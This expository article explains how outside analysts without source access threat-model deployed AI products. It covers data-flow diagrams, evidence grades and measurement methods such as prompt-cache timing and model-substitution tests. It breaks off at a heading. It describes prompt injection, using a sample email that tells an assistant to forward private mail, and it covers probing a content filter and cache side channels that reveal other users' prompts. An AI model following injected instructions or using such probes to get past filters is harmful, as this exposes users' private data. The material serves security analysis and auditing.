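# Threat modelling of deployed AI systems by outside analysts without source access

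## Threat modelling and the position of the outside analyst

Threat modelling is a structured search for what could go wrong in a system. The analyst describes the system, usually in a diagram, checks the description for ways the system could fail or be misused, and records existing or possible protections against each one. The written result is a threat model. Security engineers developed the practice for ordinary software and now apply it to products built on artificial intelligence, such as chat assistants and coding agents.

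The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a joint statement by fifteen practitioners, defines the activity as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". The analyst therefore studies a description of the system, and the findings can be no better than that description. A development team can describe its own system from direct knowledge, but most other people examining a commercial AI product have only the running product, whatever its developer has published, and their own observations.

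The standard methods originated among developers. Microsoft first wrote down a method in 1999, in an internal document called "The threats to our products". Shostack's 2008 workshop paper, *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, describes the next decade of revisions, which aimed at a process that engineers with a little security knowledge could apply to their own designs. Most of what practitioners have written since is also about threats to their own products.

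### The four questions

Adam Shostack, who ran the Microsoft process when he wrote that paper, later reduced threat modelling to four questions. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains why he worded each as he did. Teams answer "What are we working on?" with a simple picture of the system, often a data-flow diagram. They answer "What can go wrong?" by identifying threats. Many use a fixed list such as STRIDE, for security, or LINDDUN, for privacy; others build an attack tree, which starts from an attacker's goal and breaks it into steps. "What are we going to do about it?" has four possible answers for each risk: mitigate it, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. "Did we do a good job?" began as a nearly mechanical check of whether the team had drawn a diagram, found threats, and filed and fixed the bugs. It later widened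 into a discussion of whether the work was effective and efficient.

Shostack's early versions used "you", which he came to think sounded like a consultant, and he changed it to "we" so that the people who build the system would take part. He also prefers "working on" to "building", because a system that people are still changing has what he calls "change energy", and a proposed fix is more likely to fit in with work already under way. He thinks each team can deal best with threats to its own part of the system. He grants that some threats show up only when somebody looks at the whole, but warns that people can act on a smaller share of the analysis as the view widens and the builders have less say in it.

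An outside analyst is at the far end of that scale. The first question becomes "what are they running?", and the analyst has to guess part of the answer. The second stays almost the same. For the third, the outsider can publish advice, warn users or decline to buy the product, but cannot change its code. The fourth is harder to answer because the outsider lacks the firmest check, which is to compare the threat model with the source code. Shostack describes how reviewers at Microsoft compared the final diagram with the final code, and named individuals signed off that the threat model was accurate.

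### The diagram

A data-flow diagram shows a system as four types of element. An external entity is a person, website or other system beyond the developer's control. A process is running code. A data store holds data at rest, in a file or a database, and a data flow is information moving between any of the others. Microsoft added a fifth symbol, the trust boundary, a dotted line where data passes between parts that are trusted to different degrees. Shostack describes the two sides as operating at different privilege levels. His typical diagram had between 10 and 150 elements, not counting trust boundaries.

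His table defines an external entity as something "outside your control", which assumes that the reader is building the system. An outsider who took this literally would treat the whole product as one external entity. Outside analysts therefore have to draw the diagram from the developer's standpoint, even though they observe the product from their own.

Trust boundaries are the hardest part of the diagram to place. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft tutorial by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, calls them perhaps the most subjective of the symbols, because trust depends on what someone is being trusted to do. The tutorial also gives a few rules for catching a bad diagram: data cannot appear from nowhere, every store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads it, and some process has to carry the data between them. In its worked example, a database of sales figures, the first drawing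 had a store that nobody read, because the customer had never mentioned a reader. The rule exposed this gap without anyone looking at the code.

### The parts of a deployed AI product

The system that users call "the AI" is a language model surrounded by a good deal of ordinary software. A user's message goes to the orchestrator, the software that assembles the model's input, calls tools and passes on the output. The orchestrator adds the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and descriptions of the available tools, which are functions such as searching, sending mail or running code. It also adds passages that a retrieval component has fetched from a document collection or the web, and memory, which means earlier conversation or facts saved from past sessions. The model then produces either an answer or a request for a tool. If it requests a tool, the orchestrator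 runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model. A content filter may inspect the input, the output or both, and block what it inspects. The system keeps logs of this process.

*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), a paper from Intel, counts nearly all of these additions as components of a single asset, the model's input. In a data-flow diagram the model, the orchestrator and the filter are processes, while the saved memory, the document collection and the logs are data stores. A tool can be a process or an external entity, depending on who runs it.

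Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source, such as a web page, an email or a third party's tool description, that a model treats as an instruction. It is possible because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the untrusted text in a single input. Anyone who can add to any part of that input can try to influence the model's answer and its tool calls.

### Threat, vulnerability and attack

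*Threat Modeling Web Applications* (Meier, Mackman and Wastell, 2005) distinguishes between threats, vulnerabilities and attacks, terms that people often use interchangeably. A threat is a possible event that would damage something of value. A vulnerability is a weakness that makes an exploit possible. An attack is an action that uses one or more vulnerabilities to bring the threat about. For an assistant that reads and sends a person's email, the threat might be that private mail reaches a stranger. The vulnerability might be that the assistant follows instructions in incoming messages and can send mail without asking. The attack would then be a message that tells the assistant to forward last month's correspondence.

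A threat need not involve malice. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, counts human error, equipment failure and natural disaster as accidental threats, and complains that writers frequently say "threat" when they mean a vulnerability or the act of exploiting one.

The distinction matters in practice for an outside analyst. Anyone who knows that the assistant reads and sends mail can state the threat. Claiming the vulnerability requires some knowledge of how the product handles incoming text and whether it asks for confirmation. Demonstrating the attack requires an account, and possibly permission. An outside analyst may therefore have enough evidence to list threats but not to call them vulnerabilities.

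### Where an analyst can stand

Analysts of the same product can differ widely in what they see. The table lists six positions, from least to most access.

| Position | What the analyst has | Who typically holds it | Outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of public documents | Help pages, privacy policies, technical reports, court filings | Journalists, civil society groups, regulators before they use their powers | Yes |
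| Ordinary user | The product's behaviour within an account | Journalists, academics, consumers | Yes |
| API customer | Requests sent by program, settings, error messages, usage figures | Business customers, academics, rival firms | Yes |
| Holder of the client software | The app or browser extension, and its traffic on the holder's own device | Academics, independent security researchers, rival firms | Yes |
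| Hired tester | Whatever the contract grants: permission and a contact, often documents, sometimes code | Security firms | No |
| Insider with source | Code, design documents, colleagues | The developer's staff | No |

An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's own software send requests to the product. One analyst can hold all of the first four positions at once. A university group, for example, may read the documentation, hold a consumer account, pay for the API and take the mobile app apart. The group is still outside, because an outside analyst is someone without the system's source code, its internal design documents or a place in the developer's organisation.

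The hired tester is the borderline case. Shirey defines a "tiger team" as a group of evaluators whom a system's managers employ to run penetration tests. Such a team may start with no more information than a stranger has, but it has permission to attack and someone to ask about confusing results, and it is in some sense part of the organisation for the length of the contract. A regulator starts as an outside analyst, reading the same web pages as everyone else, and stops being one when it uses its legal powers to make the developer hand over design documents.

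Business customers are also hard to classify, since many build products on somebody else's model. They are insiders to their own prompts, tools and data but outsiders to the underlying model. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues say it is increasingly common for defenders to have little or no view of large parts of the infrastructure on which others trained or deployed the AI they depend on. They advise defenders to write down and justify security assumptions about each such component, even a completely closed one. This advice gives insiders an outsider's technique, which suggests that "outside" describes a relation to each part of a system as much as to the whole.

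### Neighbouring activities

A penetration tester attacks a running system within an agreed scope and reports weaknesses that the tester has shown can be exploited. A red team plays an adversary with a goal, and may test people and alarms as well as software. AI companies also use the term for attempts to make a model produce harmful output. An auditor compares a system or an organisation with criteria set in advance and normally has a right to see the evidence. Product certification under the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation, is similar. According to Shirey, an accredited, independent laboratory analyses and tests a product against a stated set of security claims.

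Threat modelling works from a description of the system, so it can cover parts that nobody has attacked, but most of the threats it identifies are unproven. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling* presents starting from the architecture as an advantage over reacting to "random" issues from penetration tests. Threat modelling and attack testing can also inform each other. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) cites security researchers who drew up an ad hoc threat model of an application that incorporated ChatGPT, then used that threat model to attack the application successfully.

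Machine-learning papers use "threat model" for something much smaller, a paragraph of assumptions about the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists the usual contents as the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and explains that unless these are stated, the claim that a defence works is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that success rates from attacks under different threat models cannot be compared directly. Recent papers state the assumptions more formally. *SoK* (2026), a study of attackers who collude, writes them as a tuple of seven sets, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) places each attacker on four axes: position, knowledge, goal and persistence. Stating these assumptions doesn't require a diagram of a particular product or a search through its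 parts. Shostack noted both usages in 2008, giving "what's your threat model?" as a question about requirements and "can I see your threat model analysis?" as a question about a design.

In the survey of agents, a "black-box" attacker is one who sees only inputs and outputs. The term also fits many outside analysts, which can mislead, because an analyst's limited knowledge doesn't limit the attacker's. One of the design principles that Hernan and colleagues reproduce is to assume that attackers have "the sources and the specs". Outside analysts who follow it have to reason about attackers who know the product far better than they do.

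### The argument that outsiders cannot do it

The history of the methods lends itself to a simple argument:

1. The standard methods need design documents, access to the system and conversation with its developers.
2. Outside analysts have none of these.
3. Nobody can use a method without the things it needs.

It follows that outsiders cannot use the standard methods, and the only way to resist the conclusion is to deny a premise.

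There is good evidence for the first. Stellar's guide for software developers, *How do we model threats?*, says that documentation written by the development team is the crux of the first of the four questions. The Threat Modeling Manifesto says that "dialog is key" and that documents record what the dialogue established. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) examines 20 projects that the consultancy Toreon ran for nine customers. A typical project involved around ten stakeholders, including business owners, architects and developers, in sessions where views clashed and the model went through several versions. In one project, the experts spent 21 of their 45 hours in meetings with stakeholders. They spent the other 24, more than half, on analysis, preparation and checking that needed nobody from the customer present, although this work started from a diagram that the customer's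 people had helped to draw.

The instructions are less strict than the practice. *Create a Threat Model for a Web Application at Design Time* (Meier, Mackman and Wastell, 2005) tells the reader to question system administrators and to bring developers and testers together around a whiteboard. Yet it describes use cases, data flows, data schemas and deployment diagrams as useful but not essential. It does require knowledge of the application's primary function and architecture. An outsider can usually learn an AI product's function by using it, but its architecture is harder to learn, so the first premise still mostly holds there.

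The second premise is too broad as stated. An API customer has one kind of access, and a publicly sold product normally comes with some documentation, good or bad. Outsiders can count least on conversation with the developer.

The third premise assumes that a method either runs or fails, but the Microsoft tutorial gives a reason to doubt this. Hernan and colleagues realise that they do not know whether their sales database sits on the same machine as the process that writes to it. The drawing implies that it does, but the modeller may have assumed wrongly, or nobody may have decided yet. They continue anyway, noting that a remote database would probably face much the same threats as data arriving over the Internet. This is a useful finding, though a conditional one. A designer could check the condition by asking a colleague, but an outside analyst may have dozens of such conditions and no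 direct way to check most of them.

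## Drawing a data-flow diagram from public evidence

Insiders can start a data-flow diagram of an AI application from the design documents and requirements that practitioners supply, as Jedrzejewski and colleagues propose. An outside analyst has to start from the inputs and outputs that anyone with an account can see, then infer the parts that only the developer has seen.

This section illustrates the steps with an invented e-mail assistant that answers questions about a person's mail, drafts and sends replies, and books meetings in another company's calendar service.

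### Working inwards from the edge

The analyst first specifies what the diagram covers, for instance version 4.2 of the Android app, on a paid personal account, between 1 and 5 September 2026. The dates are needed because the software on the provider's servers usually shows no version number, and the provider can change it overnight. The analyst also records the plan, country, language and settings, because providers often give different accounts different features.

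The analyst next adds the external entities, which are the user, the calendar service and the outside sender. The outside sender is easier to forget than the other two because that person has no account and may never have heard of the assistant, yet writes text that the assistant will read. Asking who wrote each piece of text that the product displays or acts on helps the analyst find such entities.

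The analyst then lists the visible inputs (typed requests, incoming mail, calendar entries and settings) and outputs (answers, drafts, sent mail, new calendar events and error messages). A correct diagram must account for every item. For example, if the assistant books a meeting, an arrow must reach the calendar.

Evidence about the system's internals comes from help pages, the privacy policy, release notes, the permissions the app requests, other people's published research and the analyst's own tests. The analyst should save a dated copy of each item and link it to the part of the diagram it supports. *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* (Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, 2024) provides some experimental support for this practice. In the experiment, 24 master's students answered six questions about each of two applications. They always had the source code and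 a short description, and for one application they also had a data-flow diagram with links from its items to the relevant lines of code. They averaged 6.75 points out of 9 with the diagram and 4.79 without it.

The students also had to give evidence for each answer, and the diagram alone made no clear difference to their evidence scores. But those who reported using the links in more than half of the tasks scored about four times as high on evidence as those who used them less. The students chose how much to use the links, so the more careful ones may have used them more. The diagrams also came from the source code, which makes them far more accurate than an outsider could draw. The experiment supports drawing a diagram and keeping the links, but it doesn't show how much a partly wrong diagram would help.

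The analyst adds hidden parts last, as hypotheses, by asking what must exist between the input and the output of each visible behaviour. For example, the model cannot fetch mail or create a calendar event by itself, so there must be an orchestrator. The diagram shows the orchestrator as one program, since the argument holds however many programs it comprises. The analyst can also infer some hidden parts from measurements, such as response times.

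### Evidence grades

On a finished drawing, a process that the analyst has watched looks the same as one that the analyst has guessed at. An evidence grade on each part keeps them distinct:

- Documented: the developer, or someone else in a position to know, has stated publicly that the part exists.
- Observed: the analyst has seen the part, or data entering and leaving it.
- Inferred: something the analyst has seen or read is hard to explain without the part.
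- Assumed: the analyst has drawn the part because products of this kind usually have one, or because the diagram needs one, with no evidence from this product.

If a part is both documented and observed, "observed" is the better label, with the document cited beside it, because the analyst has also checked the document against the system. A flow counts as observed only if the analyst can see both ends.

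The grade describes the kind of evidence for a part, not the probability that the part exists. An assumed part can be nearly certain. Developers' documents are sometimes wrong or out of date, so the system may lack a part that they describe.

These four grades are our own, but several published scales serve related purposes. CycloneDX is a standard format for listing the components of a piece of software. Its Python library lets users attach a confidence score from 0 to 1 to each technique used to identify a component. In one CycloneDX example, a matching filename gets 0.1, a matching hash (a short code computed from the file's contents) gets 0.7, and a fingerprint of the code's structure gets 0.9. An outside analyst could give a content filter in the diagram a score of 0.7, but would have little to calibrate that number against, because few AI products have a published architecture.

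Ecma International's standard, *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025), has two features worth borrowing. The first is a way to mark a parts list as complete, incomplete or unknown; an outsider's list of hidden parts will nearly always be one of the last two. The second is a way to attach counter-evidence, as well as evidence, to a claim.

CERT/CC's *Report Confidence* grades reports of software flaws as Unknown, Reasonable or Confirmed, and one way to confirm a flaw is to reproduce it. Nobody can reproduce a hidden data store in the same way, which is one reason to grade the diagram separately from any flaws the analyst later reports.

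### The e-mail assistant, part by part

The diagram has three external entities, four processes and three data stores. All the evidence in the two tables is invented.

| Element | Type | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | External entity | Observed | The analyst uses a test account |
| Outside sender | External entity | Observed | The analyst writes to the test account from a second address |
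| Calendar service | External entity | Observed | New events appear in the test calendar |
| Client app | Process | Observed | The analyst has installed version 4.2 |
| Orchestrator | Process | Inferred | Something must fetch mail and create events on the model's behalf |
| Model | Process | Documented | The developer states on a help page that a language model writes the replies |
| Content filter | Process | Inferred | Some requests produce an identical refusal every time, while other refusals vary in wording |
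| Mailbox | Data store | Observed | The analyst can open it in an ordinary mail program |
| Assistant memory | Data store | Observed | A settings page lists facts from earlier sessions |
| Provider's logs | Data store | Documented | The provider states in its privacy policy that it keeps records of requests for 30 days |

Ten flows connect these elements. A two-way exchange counts as one flow.

| Flow | Grade | Evidence |
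|---|---|---|
| User–client | Observed | The user types requests and reads answers |
| Client–orchestrator | Inferred | Each request sends traffic from the phone to the provider's server, where the orchestrator presumably runs |
| Sender–mailbox | Observed | Test messages arrive, and replies reach the second address |
| Mailbox–orchestrator | Inferred | The assistant can summarise a message that arrived a minute ago |
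| Orchestrator–filter | Assumed | Nothing shows that the filter receives the request before the model does |
| Filter–model | Assumed | As above |
| Model–orchestrator | Inferred | Bookings follow the model's answer, so its output must reach software that can act on it |
| Orchestrator–memory | Inferred | A fact from one session affects the next |
| Orchestrator–calendar | Documented | The developer states that its servers, not the phone, create the events |
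| Orchestrator–logs | Assumed | The privacy policy gives no detail about what writes the logs |

The analyst observed six of the ten elements but only two of the ten flows. Each of the other eight flows has at least one end that the analyst cannot see. Anyone who judged the diagram by its elements would think it better supported than it is. The gaps in the flows matter because an attack has to travel along them.

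The Microsoft tutorial by Hernan and colleagues gives rules for spotting a bad diagram, and this one breaks two of them. Every data store needs a reader, but the diagram shows none for the logs. The provider presumably keeps the logs for a purpose, so the analyst should look for evidence of staff, a monitoring program or a training process that uses them. The rules also require a process to carry data into a store, but the diagram shows the outside sender's message going straight into the mailbox. The missing process is a mail server, which might remove or flag suspicious messages before they reach the mailbox. The analyst can treat the mail server as part of the mailbox to keep the diagram small, as long as they note the decision.

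### Placing the trust boundaries

Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020), in *Security Threat Modeling*, find three meanings of "trust boundary" in use. A boundary can separate levels of trust or privilege, record an assumption about where an attacker can reach, or show deployment, such as which parts run on the same local network. *Threat Model Thursday*, a reply to that paper on the Shostack + Friends Blog, adds a fourth meaning, in which some control separates principals (the people or programs that act in the system).

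Outsiders can seldom see how a provider has deployed its software, but they can see some of the controls, such as sign-in pages and permission requests, because users have to see them. In the e-mail assistant, the boundary between the client and the orchestrator is observed because the server requires a sign-in. The boundary between the orchestrator and the calendar is also observed, since the user has to approve access on a consent screen, as is the one between the outside sender and the mailbox, since anyone who knows the address can put text into the mailbox.

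Whether there is a boundary between the mailbox and the orchestrator depends on what the analyst means by "boundary". If the provider hosts both on one network, there is no deployment boundary between them, but there is still a privilege boundary, because a stranger's text is entering software that can send mail in the user's name. An analyst who drew only the boundary at the mailbox's entrance would be treating every message as trustworthy once it had arrived. It is safer to also draw the one between the mailbox and the orchestrator, grade it inferred, and write the intended meaning beside it.

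A fifth boundary may lie between the filter and the model, if another company supplies the model. This developer has not named a supplier, so the analyst is assuming this boundary and should draw it with a question mark.

### Reference architectures as hypotheses

A reference architecture is a general map of the parts that systems of a given type usually have. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, presents MAESTRO, a reference architecture for AI agents. It has seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and other software. Huang wrote it for security engineers, researchers and developers, and the first step is to break the system down into these layers.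 An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine recommends MAESTRO for answering "what are we working on?" when the AI is a "black box".

An outsider can still use the layers to decide where to look. Huang's data operations layer includes databases, retrieval pipelines and vector stores (databases that find passages by similarity of meaning). This gives the analyst of the e-mail assistant a reason to ask whether the provider keeps a searchable copy of the mail. The evaluation and observability layer covers monitoring, which again raises the question of who reads the logs.

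A developer who breaks down a system by layers can see when a layer is empty, but an outsider cannot and will be tempted to fill it. Huang's security layer assumes that AI agents also serve as security tools, and the ecosystem layer includes agent registries and marketplaces with ratings and prices. A small e-mail assistant may have none of these. If the analyst draws a security agent anyway, the later steps will produce threats against it, such as poisoning its training data, and a reader will not be able to tell that the agent came from Huang's layers rather than from evidence about the system.

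Reference architectures also change independently of the products. Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review, has ten layers instead of seven, and the companion paper, *AI Agents* (2026), groups them into three domains. This June 2026 revision added no parts to the e-mail assistant. An analyst should therefore grade a part "assumed" if its only support is a reference architecture, and may do better to keep it on a separate list of questions until evidence from the product turns up.

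### Two diagrams, one body of evidence

Suppose the assistant correctly answers a question about a three-year-old message. In the diagram above, the orchestrator searches the mailbox whenever the user asks something. In another possible diagram, the provider has already copied all the mail into a search index, and the orchestrator reads the index. Either design could produce the correct answer, so asking about more old messages would not show which one the provider uses. The difference matters because the second design adds another store of private mail, whose copies might remain after the originals are deleted.

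To tell whether the orchestrator searches the mailbox directly or uses an index, the analyst can send the test account a message containing an invented fact, wait a day without asking about it, delete the message permanently, and then ask about the fact in a new session. The fact should be gone if the orchestrator searches the mailbox directly, but it may remain in an index for a while.

Bayes' rule gives the strength of each result. The odds on one diagram against the other change by the ratio of the probabilities that each gives to the result:

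new odds = old odds × P(result if there is an index) ÷ P(result if there is none)

Suppose the analyst guesses that the assistant would still return the fact in 80 of 100 such tests if there were an index, and in 1 of 100 if there were none, perhaps because of a temporary copy elsewhere. If the assistant returns the fact, the odds of an index rise by a factor of 80. If it doesn't, they fall by a factor of only about five (0.99 ÷ 0.20), because an index that updates quickly would also have dropped the fact. These figures are guesses, but they show that only the first result would nearly settle whether there is an index.

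The content filter's position is also uncertain. The identical refusals are equally consistent with a filter that checks requests before they reach the model, as in the diagram, and one that checks the model's answers. To test this, the analyst can send a message that contains a phrase known to trigger the refusal and ask for a one-word reply. An input filter should block the message, whereas an output filter would check only the harmless reply. If the filter checks only requests, nothing inspects the model's output before the orchestrator acts on it.

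The analyst can list the possible observations, write down what each should show under the two rival diagrams, and cross out any that should show the same thing under both. The best remaining observations are easy to make, permitted, and likely to change the list of threats. If none remain, the analyst should publish both diagrams and separate the threats that hold in both from those that depend on one.

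### What the notation leaves out

In a paper subtitled "Are Data Flow Diagrams Enough?", Sion and colleagues argue that they are not, because the notation has no proper place for four kinds of information a threat modeller needs: security measures, the nature of the data, reliance on lower layers, and deployment. They grant that the diagrams are simple, work at several levels of detail and do not depend on any technology. The position paper relies on argument and an invented hospital system as its example, but the gaps are easy to check against the notation. Each gap is a bigger problem for an outside analyst than for a developer.

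The diagram of the e-mail assistant has no standard way to show whether the assistant asks for confirmation before sending mail. Schneider and colleagues ran into the same problem when they asked students whether certain connections used encryption. The right answer was always no, and the students' evidence was weaker there than on any other question. In the researchers' view, the hardest open challenge for these diagrams is to show that someone looked for a feature and found it absent. The students could at least search the code. Outside analysts can't, and a blank space in their diagram might mean that a test found no confirmation step, that nobody tested, or that no test was possible.

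The notation also treats data only as labels on arrows. According to Sion and colleagues, it therefore cannot distinguish data that a program handles as data from data that it handles as code. They give SQL injection, where a database runs an attacker's text as a command, as a common result of confusing the two. Prompt injection is much the same problem. The arrow from the mailbox to the orchestrator might be labelled "messages", which doesn't show that the model could take a message as an instruction. The analyst also cannot show whether the text in the logs is the text of the user's mail, which may be the most important privacy question about the logs.

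Products also rely on layers beneath them. In the hospital example, encryption on the network protects the patients' data, which the application itself does not encrypt. The e-mail assistant depends on a hosting company and perhaps on a model supplier, and a failure at either would also be a failure of the assistant. Which of these companies handles a given message depends on how the assistant is deployed. The developer's staff can usually find this out, but an outsider may have only a list of subcontractors.

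Sion and colleagues warn that the people who do the work at best write the missing information down as textual assumptions, and at worst keep it only in their heads. An outside analyst may never have had that information.

Faily, Scandariato and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for security analysis*, caution that adding information to the diagrams endangers the simplicity that makes people willing to use them. Sion (2020), in *Automated Threat Analysis for Security and Privacy*, nevertheless extends the notation to record security and privacy measures, so that software can account for them when searching for threats. The Shostack + Friends Blog objects to the word "enough", arguing that no single definition suits everyone.

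A plain diagram with a fuller table beside it is probably the best compromise for an outsider. Besides the grade and the evidence, the table can record who wrote the data on each flow, which company seems to run each part, and which protections the analyst looked for but did not find. The entry for the mailbox–orchestrator flow might read: "text by strangers; host unknown; sent three messages containing instructions on 3 September, saw no warning".

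## Inferring hidden components from behaviour

The diagram of the e-mail assistant still has three flows that the analyst has only assumed. Measurement can sometimes raise a flow's grade from assumed to inferred or observed, where contracts and the law allow it. Researchers have measured commercial AI products through their response times, the statistics of their output, their network traffic and the software they install on a user's device. Most of these researchers were studying privacy or whether providers deal honestly, so an analyst has to work out what their results show about the parts of a diagram.

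### Response times

A language model processes a prompt token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and computes intermediate results for each. Many providers keep these results for a while so that, if a later prompt begins with the same text, the model can skip that part of the work and start its answer sooner. This is called prompt caching, and the cache is a data store of material derived from customers' prompts. If all customers share one cache, a stranger who sends a guessed text and gets an unusually quick answer learns that somebody else sent it recently.

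In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for prompt caching at 17 providers in September and October 2024. Their null hypothesis was that the provider stores nothing from one user's prompt (the "victim") that affects how quickly it answers a second user (the "attacker"). They collected two samples of 250 response times. For the "miss" sample, a user sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which nobody could plausibly have sent before. For the "hit" sample, the victim first sent such a prompt, up to 25 times in case the provider spread requests over several servers, and the attacker then sent a prompt that shared its first 95%. The researchers requested only one token of output each time, so the response time was mostly the time taken to process the prompt.

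Without a cache, both samples consist of misses and should have the same distribution. The researchers compared them with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is

D = the largest value, over all times t, of F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)

where F(t) is the share of responses that arrived within t seconds. A large D means that the "hit" responses tended to arrive sooner. The test assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions, which is useful because network delays rarely follow a tidy curve. The researchers rejected the null hypothesis only if so large a D had a probability below 10⁻⁸ without caching, and they tightened that threshold further when they ran several tests. A test of a chat model cost between $1.69 and $8.44 with 25 victim requests per measurement.

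Gu and colleagues tested for caching with the same user as victim and attacker, then with two users in one organisation, and finally with users in different organisations. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers of at least one model. At least five providers made changes after hearing of the results, so the findings describe the services as they were in autumn 2024.

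When a test detects a cache, the analyst adds a data store beside the model on the diagram and grades it "inferred". The level at which the cache is shared shows where the trust boundary between customers lies. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the researchers found caching within an organisation but not between organisations, as both companies' documentation stated. The negative finding is credible because the same method detected caching within an organisation in both products.

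DeepSeek documents its cache, and the cached-token counts returned by its API confirmed that the researchers had hit it, but response times for hits and misses showed no significant difference. An analyst relying on timing alone would have left this data store out of the diagram.

From the same timings, Gu and colleagues also concluded that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, reads in one direction only. OpenAI had not disclosed this. The model answered faster when a prompt had the same beginning as an earlier one but a different ending. Changing the ending changed the output, so the provider wasn't returning a stored answer. In a Transformer (the standard design for language models) that reads in both directions, the results for the early tokens depend on the later ones, so the provider could not have reused them for a prompt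 with a new ending. The conclusion assumes that the model is a Transformer.

*CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that whether a cache shows up in timings depends on model size, prompt length, server load and hardware, and describes settings in which hits are as slow as misses. It finds that larger models are more exposed, but Gu and colleagues saw no clear effect of size when they varied it on one provider's service. Providers can also hide the signal on purpose. *Mirage* (2026) proposes adding delays at the API gateway, where requests enter, which could let a provider keep the cache while removing the outsider's evidence for it.

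Many products reach their model through a reseller such as OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one interface. This makes the boundary harder to draw. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) repeated the timing test in late 2025 with three model providers, reaching each one directly, through OpenRouter's credentials, and through OpenRouter with the customer's own credentials. Fahey found sharing between accounts only with OpenRouter's credentials, probably because the provider treats all of OpenRouter's customers as one organisation. An outsider who relied on the provider's documentation would have drawn the boundary correctly for direct customers but wrongly for those using OpenRouter's credentials.

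Fahey's evidence is stronger for some providers than for others. For Fireworks, the timing difference between accounts had a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. For Groq, timing fell far short of the threshold, but the usage figures in the responses showed cached tokens every time. For OpenAI, only 4.8% of requests across accounts reported a hit, well below Fahey's 50% criterion for detection. Fahey still counts this as leakage, which is reasonable because random prompts should never match. An analyst would do well to check the usage figures before measuring timing.

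The e-mail assistant would be harder to test than an API. A cache matches prompts from their first token onwards, and the orchestrator writes the beginning of the assistant's prompts. If it puts the user's name near the top, prompts from two accounts differ from that point on. The test would then detect no sharing even if every customer shared one cache.

### Output statistics

The developer of the e-mail assistant states that a language model writes the replies but does not name the model. Even if the developer named it, analysts could not assume that it answers every request, because a provider can save money by running a compressed version or a cheaper substitute.

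Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers to each, and asks whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution. The distance between them is the Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average k(p, p′) + average k(q, q′) − 2 × average k(p, q)

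Here p and p′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, q and q′ are two answers from the API, and k measures similarity. Gao and colleagues mainly measured similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character or token. As an invented example, suppose the average similarity between answers is 0.30 within each set. If the average between the sets is also 0.30, the distance is 0. If it is 0.25, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.10. Even two samples from the same model will differ a little by chance, so the tester can shuffle the answers between the sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart as the original ones.

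In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the rate at which it detected a real change) of 77.4% against watermarks and reductions in numerical precision. The researchers then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies in the summer of 2024, each serving one of four Llama models, and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those produced by the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

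The distance alone did not show what a provider had changed. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, but its answers looked less varied than the reference answers, which might reflect a sampling setting as easily as a new model. A pass does not prove that the models match, because the similarity measure can give a distance of zero for two different distributions, and the test had little power to detect the mildest reduction in precision. The test also needs reference answers. Anyone with the hardware can generate them from Llama, but for a closed model the analyst has to compare a reseller with the original developer's API, or an API with its own earlier answers.

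Later tests need fewer answers or look for subtler substitutions. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer per prompt from the suspect API. The tester checks how the reference model would have ranked the tokens in that answer. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. Across 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions tried and raised no false alarms in 16 controls.

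A provider might also send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that no single response can reveal this, and that an overly sensitive test will wrongly flag some honest providers because they run the same model in different ways. Its test had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% at each of 26 honest endpoints. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also estimates the share of requests the substitute answered, if the substitute is in the tester's library of candidates.

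Replacing a model for all requests changes the label on one process in the diagram. Replacing it for only some requests implies a router that chooses between models, and a second model that may belong to another company, with a trust boundary in front of it. Either kind of replacement could matter for the e-mail assistant, where the analyst has only assumed that there may be an outside model supplier. But these tests compare answers to identical inputs, and the orchestrator adds a system prompt that the analyst has not seen, so the assistant's answers could differ from a candidate's even if the model were the same. A close match with only one candidate would be some evidence that the assistant uses that model, though weaker evidence than the published error rates suggest.

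### Network traffic

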